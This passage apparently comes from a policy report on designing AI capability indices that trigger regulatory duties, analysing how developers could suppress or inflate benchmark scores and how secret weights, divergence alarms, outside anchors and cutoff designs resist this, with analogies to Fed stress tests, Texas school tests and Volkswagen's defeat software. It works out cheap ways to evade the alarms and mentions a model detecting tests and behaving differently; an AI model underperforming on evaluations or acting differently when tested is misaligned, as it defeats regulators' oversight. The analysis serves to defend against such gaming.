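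Whether these differences change what a developer does depends on the cost of the duty. If the duty costs 50, a developer that knows the weights will hide, because hiding costs only 37.4. If the weights are secret, being sure of escaping the duty costs slightly more than complying with it. Hiding on the guess that the weights are equal costs 44.0, so it is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 88%. If the duty costs 100, every strategy in the table except the last is worthwhile.

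Secrecy also changes how a developer games the index. A developer unsure of the weights has reason to spread its cuts across the scores, just as the worker spreads his effort. It may do so even if it isn't particularly averse to risk, because it gains nothing if the index falls by slightly less than required. The employer benefits from this balance, but here it makes the gaming harder to detect, because the scores fall together and keep roughly their usual pattern.

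Secret weights are more useful against upward gaming. A developer that wants a high index for its advertising can't tell which component would raise the index most for the least effort, so it has to raise many scores. Training for many different tests is more likely to improve the model than training for one. The developer could still publish its best individual scores, since customers can read those without an index.

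### How secret weights leak

Anyone who sees enough component scores alongside the resulting index can work out the weights. Suppose an index has three components. One model scores 80, 50 and 60 and gets an index of 66, while another scores 60, 70 and 50 and gets 60. If the weights are $a$, $b$ and $c$, then

$$80a + 50b + 60c = 66,\qquad 60a + 70b + 50c = 60,\qquad a + b + c = 1.$$

The only solution is $a = 0.44$, $b = 0.28$ and $c = 0.28$. A developer can therefore work out all three weights from two published results. An index with five components would normally require four results, and frontier developers release enough models to provide them within months.

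Rounding the published index to the nearest whole number doesn't help much, because the two results still show that $a$ is between 0.41 and 0.47, and each new result can narrow the range. Publishing only whether a model has reached the cutoff reveals less, but a developer could still learn about the weights from several near misses. Large developers would learn fastest because they submit more models, just as companies with many private versions on Chatbot Arena collected more of its data.

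The compiler could withhold the component scores and publish only the index. This works only if an outside evaluator runs the tests and doesn't give the developer the results. A developer that runs its own benchmarks already knows its scores and can also test its rivals' public models. Withholding scores also prevents independent researchers from checking the index or noticing an odd change in one component.

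Another option is to redraw the weights each time, so that old results reveal only their range or average. But then the index can change when the model doesn't. Even if the compiler only shuffled the five weights in the worked example, the same honest scores could give an index anywhere from 63 to 69. A model three points weaker on every component could get anything from 60 to 66, and whether it faced the duty would depend on chance. Drawing the weights from a narrow range would reduce this unfairness, but it would also make them easier for the developer to predict.

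A compiler might instead change the weights in response to gaming, for example by moving weight away from coding after coding scores become unreliable. Björkegren and colleagues tested a similar approach in a simulation like the one described earlier, in which a policymaker periodically refits a prediction rule to people's latest behaviour. The rule's average squared error in use was about 4,200 at first, 1,500 after one refit and 4,200 after the next, and it was still swinging after a thousand rounds. Each new rule moved weight away from the behaviour that people had just manipulated, so people manipulated something else. Repeated refitting can settle in other settings, but a compiler can't assume that each correction will improve the index.

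### Publishing weights that resist gaming

A regulator that knows the cost figures can get the same protection without keeping the weights secret. As calculated earlier, publishing weights proportional to those figures also forces the developer to spend 63.4, though such weights reflect how easily each part of the index can be gamed rather than how much danger it indicates. They also lower this model's honest index to 61.7, so the cutoff would have to fall to about 58.4 to keep the model 3.25 points above it.

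A designer could instead set each weight halfway between its original value and its gaming-resistant one. This would raise the cost of the attack to 54.0, which is nearly two thirds of the possible increase and more than the cost of defeating secret weights when the developer knows its honest index. The new honest index would be about 63.5, so the cutoff would still have to move, but by less than under the fully gaming-resistant weights.

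The best evidence on how published and secret rules compare in practice comes from the later stage of the experiment in Kenya that measured how hard it is to change phone habits. Björkegren and colleagues offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if an app guessed from their phone use that they had some characteristic, such as a high income. Some participants faced an ordinary prediction rule, and others faced one designed to account for manipulation. The researchers also kept the rule secret from some participants, telling them only which characteristic earned the reward. They showed the others the formula and, according to the study's appendix, gave them sliders to see what different habits would earn them.

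The gaming-resistant rule for income gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to fake. It cut the penalty for each outgoing text from about 0.4 US cents to 0.1 and gave no weight to incoming texts. It hardly changed the reward for outgoing calls, which were harder to fake.

The table shows the typical payment error across all the characteristics, which is the gap between what the app paid and what it would have paid with accurate information.

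| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Gaming-resistant rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. When the gaming-resistant rule was disclosed, its error was only 9.3% above that of the secret ordinary rule, and 11% above its own error when secret. The 2023 draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported 17% instead of 23% and 6% instead of 9.3%, so the exact sizes depend somewhat on the analysis. In every version, the gaming-resistant rule removed more than half of the error that disclosure added.

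Secrecy still gave the most accurate payments. People facing a secret rule often guessed wrong, and only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could see the formula. However, the experiment's conditions favoured secrecy. Björkegren and colleagues made sure that nobody faced a secret rule after seeing the formula for the same characteristic, and participants had little time to learn from one another. AI developers would have years to do so, and far more than $10 at stake. The phone data also predicted income poorly even when nobody was manipulating it, so the percentages may not carry over to benchmarks.

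Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, explain why a designer should commit to gaming-resistant weights in advance. In their model, the best policy gives manipulable data less weight than the designer would want to give them after seeing them. Suppose the compiler lowers coding's weight from 0.30 to 0.10. Developers then have little reason to game the coding score, so it becomes a more reliable guide to capability. That will tempt the compiler to raise the weight again, and if developers expect it to do so, they will start gaming the score before the weight changes.

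Manipulable data need this treatment because developers differ in their ability to game. Frankel and Kartik's earlier work, which Björkegren and colleagues summarise, shows that unobserved differences in how easily people can manipulate their behaviour "muddle" the link between what people do and what they are like. If every developer lowered its coding score by seven points, a regulator could add seven back, but it can't correct the scores if one developer lowers its score by seven and another by two, and it doesn't know which did which.

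Publishing the weights makes this commitment easier to believe, because everyone can see if the compiler changes them. If the weights were secret, the compiler could promise to keep coding's weight low, but developers couldn't check.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The main example of secret models with legal force comes from American banking. Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold. The Fed has published the scenario and general descriptions of its models, but not enough detail for banks to reproduce their own results. Banks want their estimated losses to be low, much as an AI developer might want to stay under a cutoff.

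Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analyse this kind of secrecy in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). If a bank knows the regulator's model, it can invest in assets whose risks the model underestimates. If it doesn't, it may fear failing the test and avoid risky investments that would have benefited society. Leitner and Williams show that if the regulator can adjust the pass mark, it should reveal the model when it is sufficiently uncertain about the banks' characteristics. A stricter pass mark can then limit gaming.

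An AI developer facing secret weights might make a similar mistake. Suppose it could improve its model's coding without making the model noticeably more dangerous. If it knew that coding had a weight of 0.10, it could calculate that a five-point improvement would add only half a point to the index. With the weight secret, it might fear a weight of 0.50 and abandon the improvement.

In December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other business groups also challenged the secrecy in court, arguing that the Fed could not lawfully set capital requirements using models and scenarios the public had had no chance to comment on. The day before they sued, the Fed had announced plans to make the tests more transparent. In October 2025 it proposed publishing its models in detail and taking public comments on them and on the annual scenarios. Michael Barr, a member of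 its board, opposed the proposal, partly because he expected banks to game the published models. In February 2026 the board decided to leave the existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models.

The Fed's experience shows that a regulator can use secret models for years, but also that secrecy becomes a legal weakness once the results impose large costs. The comparison with AI is inexact because banks can use extensive data on past losses to dispute a model, while nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. If anything, this lack of data makes secret weights harder to defend for an AI index, because the compiler would be asking companies to trust judgements that it could not easily test.

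### Notice, accountability and discretion

Lawyers would object that a developer may not be able to know in advance what the law requires. This objection is strongest if the developer can be punished for failing to take precautions before the index showed that they were required, and weaker if the duty begins only when the regulator notifies the developer and allows time to comply. Some laws also use criteria without fixed weights, as the EU AI Act does for models that the Commission designates individually. Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who favour somewhat vague standards in taxation and contracts because precise rules are easier to evade. But a decision under a vague standard usually comes with reasons that a company can dispute in court, whereas a secret formula gives the company only a number.

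Secrecy also makes it harder to catch the compiler's mistakes. If someone accidentally entered a weight of 0.03 for coding instead of 0.30, outsiders could find the error in a published formula within minutes. If the formula were secret, they would have to infer the weight from the results, so the public could hold the compiler to account only by uncovering what was meant to stay secret.

A dishonest compiler could do more harm by settling the weights after seeing the scores. In the worked example, shuffling the same five weights gives the model an index between 63 and 69, so if the cutoff were 65, the compiler could decide whether the developer faced the duty. A compiler could prevent this by depositing the weights with a court or auditor before testing begins and publishing them afterwards. It would then have to draw new weights for the next round, with the unfairness that redrawing brings.

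A designer should probably publish the weights and shift them partway towards components that are hard to move. Secret weights make downward gaming at most moderately harder once a developer knows its honest index, and a few published results can reveal them. Secrecy makes more sense for a single round of testing, or temporarily while the regulator works out how easily developers can move each component.

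The case for keeping test questions private is much stronger than the case for keeping the weights secret. A developer that knows coding has a weight of 0.30 still has to find a way to change its coding score, and having the questions gives it one, because it can train its model on the answers. Private questions also cause fewer problems of fair notice, since developers can still know what each test covers and how much it counts. But they do little to stop a developer from deliberately testing its model in a way that understates its abilities, so the regulator would still need to control the test harness or run the tests itself.

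## Using disagreement between indicators as the alarm

A divergence alarm might catch a developer that deliberately tests its model badly, because the regulator checks whether indicators that normally move together have stopped doing so.

A regulator can compare the readings with one another or with something outside the developer's control. When the café owner at the bathing lake fills his bottle from the clean stream, the sample contains fewer bacteria and is less cloudy. Those two readings still agree because they come from the same bottle. The local doctor's count of stomach upsets, which the owner can't change, would stay high. This count is an *outside anchor*, a reading that the developer cannot easily move and that the regulator uses to check the others.

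### Comparing the components with one another

Suppose the model's honest scores in the worked index follow the same pattern as earlier models' scores. Coding is usually 4 points above a model's own average, general knowledge 14 above, mathematics 1 below, cyber 6 below and biology 11 below. Suppose also that each score has its own random error with a standard deviation of 3 points.

For each new model, the compiler can measure how far the scores depart from the usual pattern. If $y_i$ is the score on component $i$, $\bar y$ is the model's average score and $p_i$ is the usual difference between the two, the statistic is

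$$T = \sum_i \left(\frac{y_i - \bar y - p_i}{3}\right)^2.$$

For an honest model, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the five scores because their average is subtracted from each. It averages 4 and exceeds 9.49 only 5% of the time. The compiler sets the alarm at 9.49 and accepts that rate of false alarms.

The cheapest attack, which costs 37.4, lowers the coding score by 6.9 points and the average score by 2.8. Coding therefore falls 4.1 points relative to the average, which adds about 1.9 to $T$. The other four components add 0.6, so the attack adds 2.5. Chance alone contributes about 4, so a gamed model will typically have a $T$ of about 6.5, well below the alarm threshold.

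A developer that starts 6.5 points above the cutoff instead of 3.25 has to make every reduction twice as large. Because the statistic uses squares, the attack then adds four times as much to it, or 10.2, and usually sets off the alarm.

| What the developer does | Added to $T$ | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0 | 5% |
| Lowers every score by 3.25 | 0 | 5% |
| Cuts high scores more than low ones, because the weights are secret | 1.4 | 13% |
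| Guesses that secret weights are equal | 1.9 | 16% |
| Makes the cheapest cuts from 3.25 points above the cutoff | 2.5 | 21% |
| Makes the cheapest cuts from 6.5 points above | 10.2 | 73% |
| Cuts only coding, by 10.8 points | 10.4 | 74% |
| Raises only coding, by 15 points | 20.0 | 96% |

This check is good at catching a developer that moves one score a long way, which includes most crude inflation. It can't detect uniform suppression, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the pattern intact. Secret weights make the check slightly weaker because they lead developers to spread their cuts across several scores, so combining the two defences would give less protection than expected.

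A developer that knows about the alarm can also avoid it cheaply. Suppose it makes cuts halfway between the cheapest cuts and uniform suppression. The index still falls by 3.25 points, and the amount added to $T$ falls by three quarters, to 0.6, while the cost rises only from 37.4 to 43.9. For the developer that starts 6.5 points above the cutoff, the same compromise costs 17% more than the cheapest attack and lowers the chance of an alarm from 73% to 21%.

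### Adding an anchor

Suppose an outside evaluator runs the cyber test and the developer can't influence it. To lower the index by 3.25 points, the developer has to suppress the other four components, which have a combined weight of 0.75. If it suppresses them equally, each has to fall by 3.25 ÷ 0.75, or about 4.3 points. This costs 75.1, compared with 63.4 for suppressing all five equally.

The compiler compares the average of those four scores with the cyber score, allowing for the usual difference between them. The average has a random error of 1.5 points and the cyber score an error of 3, so the standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.35$. The 4.3-point fall is only about 1.3 standard deviations. If the compiler sets the alarm so that 5% of models from honest developers trigger it by scoring too low relative to the anchor, the alarm will catch this developer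 36% of the time.

The chance of an alarm rises quickly for models further above the cutoff. A developer whose model is 6.5 points above has to take 8.7 points off each of the four scores, and the alarm catches this 83% of the time. If the model is 10 points above, the developer has to take off 13.3, a gap of about four standard deviations, and the alarm will almost certainly catch it.

The easiest attack under this arrangement again mainly lowers the coding score, by 7.8 points. The four scores then fall by an average of only 3.5 points, so the chance of an anchored alarm is 27% for the developer 3.25 points above the cutoff and 67% for the one 6.5 points above. But the coding score is now out of line with the other scores, so the compiler should run both checks.

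Detection therefore improves the further a model's true level is above the cutoff, with or without an anchor, unless there is no anchor and the developer keeps the pattern intact. But hiding is mainly worthwhile close to the cutoff (up to about 3.8 points above it if the duty costs 50), where both alarms usually miss it. A developer that reports 62 for a model whose true level is 65 still hides much less than one that reports 62 for a model at 72, so the alarm limits how much a developer can hide more than it limits how many developers hide something.

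A more precise anchor would narrow the range in which developers can lower their scores undetected. If the evaluator repeated the cyber test enough times to reduce its random error from 3 points to 1, the alarm would detect uniform cuts to the other four scores 78% of the time instead of 36%, even for the developer 3.25 points above the cutoff. Extra runs of the anchor are probably a better use of the regulator's money than extra runs of tests the developer can influence.

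### Texas schools and the national test

American schools provide unusually good evidence about anchors. In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass a state test called TAAS to graduate from high school. The scores also affected how the state judged teachers and principals, and sometimes what they were paid. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared the gains with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with no rewards or penalties attached.

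Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of Texan fourth graders rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the group of students. On NAEP they rose by only 0.13 to 0.15, and scores were rising elsewhere in the country too. The gap between black and white students shrank on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about twice as large on NAEP as on the state test.

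Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the students took the state tests. They compared the schools' average scores using correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The three outside tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another, and the state's reading and mathematics tests had a correlation of 0.85. But the correlations between the state tests and the outside tests ranged from only −0.07 to 0.21.

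The state mathematics test agreed far better with the state reading test than with another mathematics test, so a check that compared only the two state tests would have found nothing wrong. The schools all came from one part of Texas and were not a representative sample, so the researchers were reluctant to generalise. Still, their result is a real example of components that agree with one another but not with an anchor.

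The comparison could not show why the scores had diverged. Klein and colleagues thought intensive preparation for the state test was a plausible explanation, since Texas published the questions each year and the next year's were similar. Some of the gains were real. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas also improved much more than the rest of the country on NAEP, though its gains on the state test were even larger.

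The anchor itself was open to interpretation. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* reviewed Klein and colleagues' study alongside an earlier one, also from the research organisation RAND, that had praised Texas's NAEP results. The earlier study compared states after adjusting for their students' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues asked whether the gains on the two tests matched. Both used NAEP, but their conclusions depended on which comparison they made. An AI regulator should therefore decide exactly which comparison will set off its alarm before it sees any scores.

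### Building the check into the test

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes the practical drawbacks of a separate anchor test. NAEP covers only three grades, does not run every year, and reports scores on a different scale from state tests. Students may make less effort on a test that has no consequences for them, and schools may exclude different students from the two tests.

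Koretz and Béguin propose putting *audit questions* inside the ordinary test, which cover the same knowledge but avoid the patterns that teachers have learned to expect. For example, one preparation book told students in Massachusetts to memorise the "popular Pythagorean ratios" 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions about right-angled triangles usually had whole-number answers. An audit question would allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number. Students who had memorised the ratios without learning the theorem could answer the usual questions but not this one.

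Similarly, if an AI benchmark's coding tasks always come in the same format, the compiler could mix in audit tasks that need the same skill but look different. A large gap between scores on the two kinds of task would suggest that the developer had trained its model for the format. If the format is irrelevant to what people are supposed to conclude from the score, a skill that disappears when the format changes is a problem with the score. Koretz and Béguin make this argument for schools, and it would also answer a developer who objected that the audit tasks are simply a different test.

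The compiler also has to decide when to introduce the audit questions. If it includes them from the start, it can measure the honest gap between the two kinds of question before anyone has adapted to the test, but it won't yet know which patterns people will exploit, and people will have longer to notice the audit questions. If it waits, it can aim the audit questions at tricks people are using, but it won't know the honest gap. Koretz and Béguin suggest rotating several sets of audit questions, or measuring the honest gap by giving both kinds of question to students in a place where the test has no consequences. For an AI index, the nearest equivalent would be to run both kinds on models finished before the trigger existed.

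A regulator without an honest starting point can still check whether gaps are larger where the incentive is stronger. Kentucky reused some test questions. In an earlier study that Koretz and Béguin describe, students at the schools whose scores had risen fastest did slightly worse on new questions, relative to reused ones, than students at other schools. This pattern appeared in three of four comparisons for mathematics, but not in reading.

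Koretz, Jennings and colleagues ran the first trials of built-in audit questions in New York, where score inflation was already well known (*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, 2016). Over the state test's first three years, eighth-grade mathematics scores had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP scores did over a similar period. Two senior education officials had publicly called the state results misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable.

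In many of the trials, the gap between ordinary and audit questions was related, as expected, to school poverty and to whether students had scored just below the "Proficient" level the year before. Improvement by students just below that level would help a school most, just as developers near a cutoff have the most to gain from a small change. There was no such relationship in some other trials. In one of the three studies, the researchers could put at most four audit questions in each version of the test, which made any gap hard to measure. An index compiler who adds only a few audit tasks to a benchmark would have the same problem.

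### Volkswagen's laboratory results

Volkswagen's falsely low pollution readings are a closer parallel to a developer trying to stay under a cutoff than the inflated scores that the Texas comparison exposed. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software in some diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The cars met the American standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

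More laboratory tests of the same kind would have shown clean cars every time, because Volkswagen's software responded to the test itself. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that the software's inputs, including barometric pressure, precisely tracked the conditions of the official procedure. This amounts to uniform suppression, in which all the readings are low and agree with each other.

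The anchor came from West Virginia University, where Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit. One car covered nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, and two of the three were also tested in a Californian laboratory. On the road, emissions from the two Volkswagens were 15 to 35 times the standard for one car and 5 to 20 times for the other, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

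A gap between laboratory and road results was not suspicious in itself. Research reported by the Climate and Clean Air Coalition found that diesel cars and other light diesel vehicles emitted on average 2.3 times their legal limits in real driving, so an alarm set at the legal limit would have gone off for ordinary vehicles too. The first Volkswagen stood out because even its lowest result was more than six times that average. An AI regulator would also need to know the usual gap between its anchor and its other readings before it could recognise an unusual one.

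The road study was cheap, with an original proposal of about $194,000 and a final award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). However, the divergence only started the investigation. The researchers' report is dated May 2014, and EPA did not issue its notice of violation until sixteen months later, in September 2015. AI development moves fast enough that a developer could replace the model under investigation in that time.

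### Public and held-out questions

The simplest anchor for an AI benchmark is a *held-out* set of questions, which the compiler keeps private and matches as closely as possible to the public ones. If a developer has trained its model on the public answers, the model should do worse on the held-out set.

A small held-out set can detect only large gaps. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and the benchmark has 500 public questions and 50 held-out ones. Chance alone gives the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of

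$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.068,$$

or 6.8 percentage points. Even a gap of 10 points would therefore be weak evidence. With 500 questions in each set, the standard deviation would fall to 2.9 points and a 10-point gap would be hard to explain by chance.

The two sets must also be equally hard, or the compiler must know how much harder one is. Suppose models trained before the benchmark appeared score 5 points lower on the held-out questions, and a new model scores 12 points lower. The first 5 points probably reflect harder questions, so only the other 7 need an explanation.

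AI research from 2025 and 2026 found similar divergences, though not between matched public and held-out questions. In 2025, Singh and colleagues tried Chatbot Arena training, which hardly helped on other tasks. Preparation for the Texas test may have been similarly narrow in its effects. METR's 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified in effect used software maintainers as an anchor for the automatic tests.

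Held-out questions would not have exposed the Arena training if they had also come from the Arena. They are even less useful against downward gaming, because a developer that runs its model with a poor harness will score low on both sets of questions, with no gap between them. The anchor can reveal this only if the test is run differently, as it was in the road measurements. For example, the regulator could compare the developer's results with those of an outside team that chose its own harness.

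### Honest reasons for disagreement

A model's scores on different benchmarks can also differ because developers want their models to be good at different things. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing models' actual benchmark scores with those predicted from a single capability number. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude models did better than predicted and some Gemini models did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, the pattern was reversed. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on coding and Google DeepMind more on tasks with several kinds of input. An alarm that ignored such differences would flag every Claude model as having an inflated coding score.

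Suppose genuine specialisation moves each score in the worked index by about 4 points, in addition to the 3 points of random error. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. If the compiler still assumed 3, about half of all models that had not been gamed would set off the alarm. If the compiler used 5, false alarms would return to 5%, but the chance of catching the attack that takes the least effort would fall from 21% to 10%.

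Real differences may be larger still. In Ho and colleagues' study, the capability number explained an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. If scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 20 points, the unexplained part would have a standard deviation of almost 9 points. Some of that comes from differences in harness and other noise, but the compiler has to allow for all of it, so the figures for the worked index are probably optimistic.

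Epoch AI also publishes capability values for particular fields, which a regulator could compare with the general value. For example, a model might have a general value of 155 but perform on mathematics benchmarks like a typical model at 160. But the mathematics benchmarks also count towards the general value, so unusual mathematics scores would move both values in the same direction and make the gap look smaller than it is. The cyber value would be a slightly better check because it uses many benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

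Scores near the top of a scale can create another misleading pattern. If a model already scores 97 on general knowledge but 70 on coding, an honest improvement can raise its coding score much more than its general knowledge score. The compiler should therefore estimate the usual pattern separately for weak and strong models. This is difficult for the strongest model because few others are comparable to it.

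The compiler can account for specialisation by comparing each model with its developer's earlier ones. If Claude models are usually 6 points better at coding than others, a new one that is also 6 points better is unremarkable. But a developer that quietly lowered the coding score of every new model would gradually make the low score look normal. The compiler should therefore base the usual pattern on models from before the trigger took effect, though those models will become less relevant every year.

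### How developers could game the alarm

A developer can avoid the component check by tuning all its readings together. That takes more effort than the easiest attack, but the halfway strategy shows that it needn't take much more. It can also happen without planning, because a weak harness used for every test, or a general instruction to spend less time on testing, might lower all the scores by similar amounts.

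A developer can also try to influence the indicator used as the anchor. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas was excluding more students with disabilities from NAEP while exclusions were falling nationally. More Texas students were also dropping out or repeating a year. Whether or not they were meant to, these changes may have raised the state's NAEP scores a little without any improvement in teaching. That would have made the gap between the tests look smaller than it was.

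An AI developer might lower an anchor by giving the outside evaluator a weaker version of the model, or by withholding the tools needed to get good results from it. The anchor would then fall along with the other indicators. It would be safer for the evaluator to test the version that customers use, without telling the developer which requests belong to the test. Even then, the model might detect the test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's software did.

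Someone who wants to neutralise an alarm may also argue for a very generous definition of agreement. After a new federal law made state tests more important, a panel convened by NAEP's governing board considered how to check them and concluded that "any amount of growth" on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test. Under this rule, a state gain seven times as large as the NAEP gain would have counted as confirmed. Koretz and Béguin criticise the panel for using differences in format to excuse disagreement between the tests.

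Finally, too many false alarms could persuade a regulator to ignore real ones. Suppose it checks 100 models a year, and five of them were 3.25 points above the cutoff until their developers made the cheapest cuts. The component alarm would go off for about one of those five and about five of the other 95, so about five in six investigations would find no gaming. Raising the alarm level from 9.49 to 13.28 would reduce false alarms to 1% of the models that weren't gamed, but it would also lower the chance of catching each gamed model to about 8%.

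A developer could make this worse without breaking any rule by releasing many specialised models or changing its harness often. Each release might set off the alarm for an honest reason, and after several fruitless investigations, officials would be inclined to accept the same explanation for a model whose scores the developer had suppressed. An anchor helps because it lets officials set the alarm level higher. If a developer 10 points above the cutoff lowered its other four scores together, an anchored alarm set at a level that only 1% of honest models reach would still go off about 95% of the time.

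### Comparing the defences

The table applies four defences to the worked index, again assuming 3 points of random error and no specialisation. The inflation column covers a developer that raises its coding score by 15 points, which adds 4.5 points to the original index. Unless otherwise noted, the suppression columns cover a developer 3.25 points above the cutoff. The robust public weights are proportional to the cost of moving each component, and the cutoff is adjusted for them so that the developer stays 3.25 points above it.

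| Defence | Inflating one component | Cheapest suppression | Uniform suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed weights | Some protection, because the developer doesn't know which score counts most | Cost rises from 37.4 to between 44.0 and 63.4 if the developer knows its honest index | No added protection; the cost is 63.4 whatever the weights |
| Component divergence | Caught 96% of the time | Caught 21% of the time, or 73% from 6.5 points above the cutoff | Not detected; the alarm goes off no more often than for an honest model |
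| Anchored divergence, with cyber as the anchor | Caught 30% of the time, or 97% if the anchor is an equally accurate held-out coding test | Caught 27% of the time, or 67% from 6.5 points above | Caught 36% of the time, or 99% from 10 points above, if the other four scores fall together |
| Robust public weights | The gain in the index shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.25 | Cost rises from 37.4 to 63.4 | No added protection; the cost is still 63.4 |

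## Choosing the cutoff, the timing and the consequence

All these defences are weakest just above the cutoff, where a developer can avoid the whole duty by hiding very little. A designer can weaken the incentive to hide by changing the shape of the cutoff, the dates of the tests or the size of the duty.

### Four shapes of cutoff

With public weights, lowering the worked index by $R$ points costs about $3.54R^2$. If a duty costs 50 and begins in full at 62, a developer up to 3.8 points above that cutoff gains by lowering its index to avoid the duty. A developer at 62.5 can do so for 0.9. A single cutoff is the clearest rule and needs no extra tests, but developers just above it gain the most from falsifying their index because they have to change it the least.

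A *graduated duty* grows with the index. Suppose it starts from zero at 62 and rises by 10 per point to 50 at 67. Each hidden point saves only 10, so developers stop after 1.4 points, beyond which hiding more would cost more than it saves. The developer at 65.25 reports 63.8 and still faces a duty of 18.4. However, hiding is now worthwhile for models as high as 67.7. If models are spread evenly across these levels, developers hide the same number of points in total as under the single cutoff. More developers understate their readings, but fewer models escape the duty completely.

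A graduated duty is also harder to write into law. Legislators would probably have to divide it into steps, such as a published safety plan at 62, outside testing at 64 and stricter security at 66, and each step would be a small cutoff. They could not divide a ban on release into steps.

A regulator could instead begin closer testing in a band below the cutoff. Suppose a reading of 58 only leads the regulator to run its own tests, which cost the developer 5 and decide whether the model has reached 62. To avoid these tests, the developer at 65.25 would have to lower its index by 7.25 points, which would cost 186 instead of 37.4. Even a developer at exactly 62 would have to spend 56.6 to avoid a combined testing and regulation cost of 55, so no developer with a model at or above the cutoff would gain by lowering its index.

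The band works only if the regulator's tests are much harder to game than the developer's and the band is wide enough. If hiding were half as hard as the regulator thought, the band would need to start 5.6 points below the cutoff instead of four. The main burden falls on developers with models between about 59 and 62, who go through extra tests even though their models are below the cutoff.

Another option is to draw the cutoff at random from an announced range, such as 60 to 64, after the readings are in. A model at 61 would have a one-in-four chance of facing the duty, and one at 63 a three-in-four chance. For a developer that cares only about expected cost, this is equivalent to a duty whose cost rises steadily from zero at 60 to 50 at 64. The developer at 65.25 would report the truth, and nobody would hide more than 1.8 points.

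Unlike a graduated duty, a random cutoff can be used with a ban. But two identical models could get different treatment, which would be hard to defend in court, and the regulator would have to prove that the draw was fair. The regulator would also have to draw a new cutoff for each model, because otherwise the first few decisions would reveal roughly where the cutoff was.

| Design | True levels at which hiding is worthwhile | Most points hidden | Missed warnings | False alarms |
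|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff at 62 | 62 to 65.8 | 3.8 | Models in that range escape the whole duty | None |
| Duty rising from 62 to 67 | 62 to 67.7 | 1.4 | Models up to 63.4 escape; others face a reduced duty | None |
| Outside testing from 58, duty at 62 | 58 to 59.2 | 1.2 | None, if the outside tests are accurate | Unneeded tests for models from about 59 to 62 |
| Random cutoff from 60 to 64 | 60 to 64.9 | 1.8 | Some models between 62 and 64.9 escape | Some models between 60 and 62 face the duty |

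The table assumes exact readings. With a random error of 3 points in each component, the index has an error of about 1.4 points. Under a single cutoff at 62, an honestly tested model at 64 would then escape the duty 8% of the time, and one at 60 would face it 8% of the time. If the regulator lowered the cutoff to 60, it would almost never miss the model at 64 but would catch the model at 60 half the time. A testing band can start that low because a false alarm costs the developer 5 instead of 50. The band looks like the best of the four designs for a regulator that can run good tests itself.

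### The capital surcharge on the largest banks

Banking provides the closest real case of a composite index with published weights and legal force. Since 2016, regulators have required extra capital (funds that can absorb losses) from *global systemically important banks*, or G-SIBs, whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. The 2025 list has 29 of them, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and supervisors, designed the index used to identify them. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) list the twelve indicators in the version they studied in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* The Committee has since added trading volume.

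| Category, each with a weight of 20% | Indicators | Weight of each | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposure | 20% | Year-end |
| Cross-border activity | Claims; liabilities | 10% | Year-end |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system; liabilities within it; securities issued | 6.67% | Year-end |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; hard-to-value assets; securities held for trading or sale | 6.67% | Year-end |
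| Substitutability | Assets held for clients; payments; underwriting | 6.67% | Year-end for client assets, whole year for the other two |

A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for all the banks in the Committee's sample, in hundredths of a percent. A bank with 2% of the total on every indicator scores 200. At 130, a bank becomes a G-SIB and faces a surcharge of 1% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Scores from 130 up fall into "buckets" 100 points wide, and each of the three buckets after the first adds half a percentage point to the surcharge. A bank with risk-weighted assets of €500 billion and a score of 232 would therefore need €2.5 billion less capital if it lowered its score by three points.

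Ten of the twelve indicators, with nearly 87% of the weight, come from the balance sheet on the last day of the bank's financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking its balance sheet in December and expanding it again in January, a practice known as *window dressing*.

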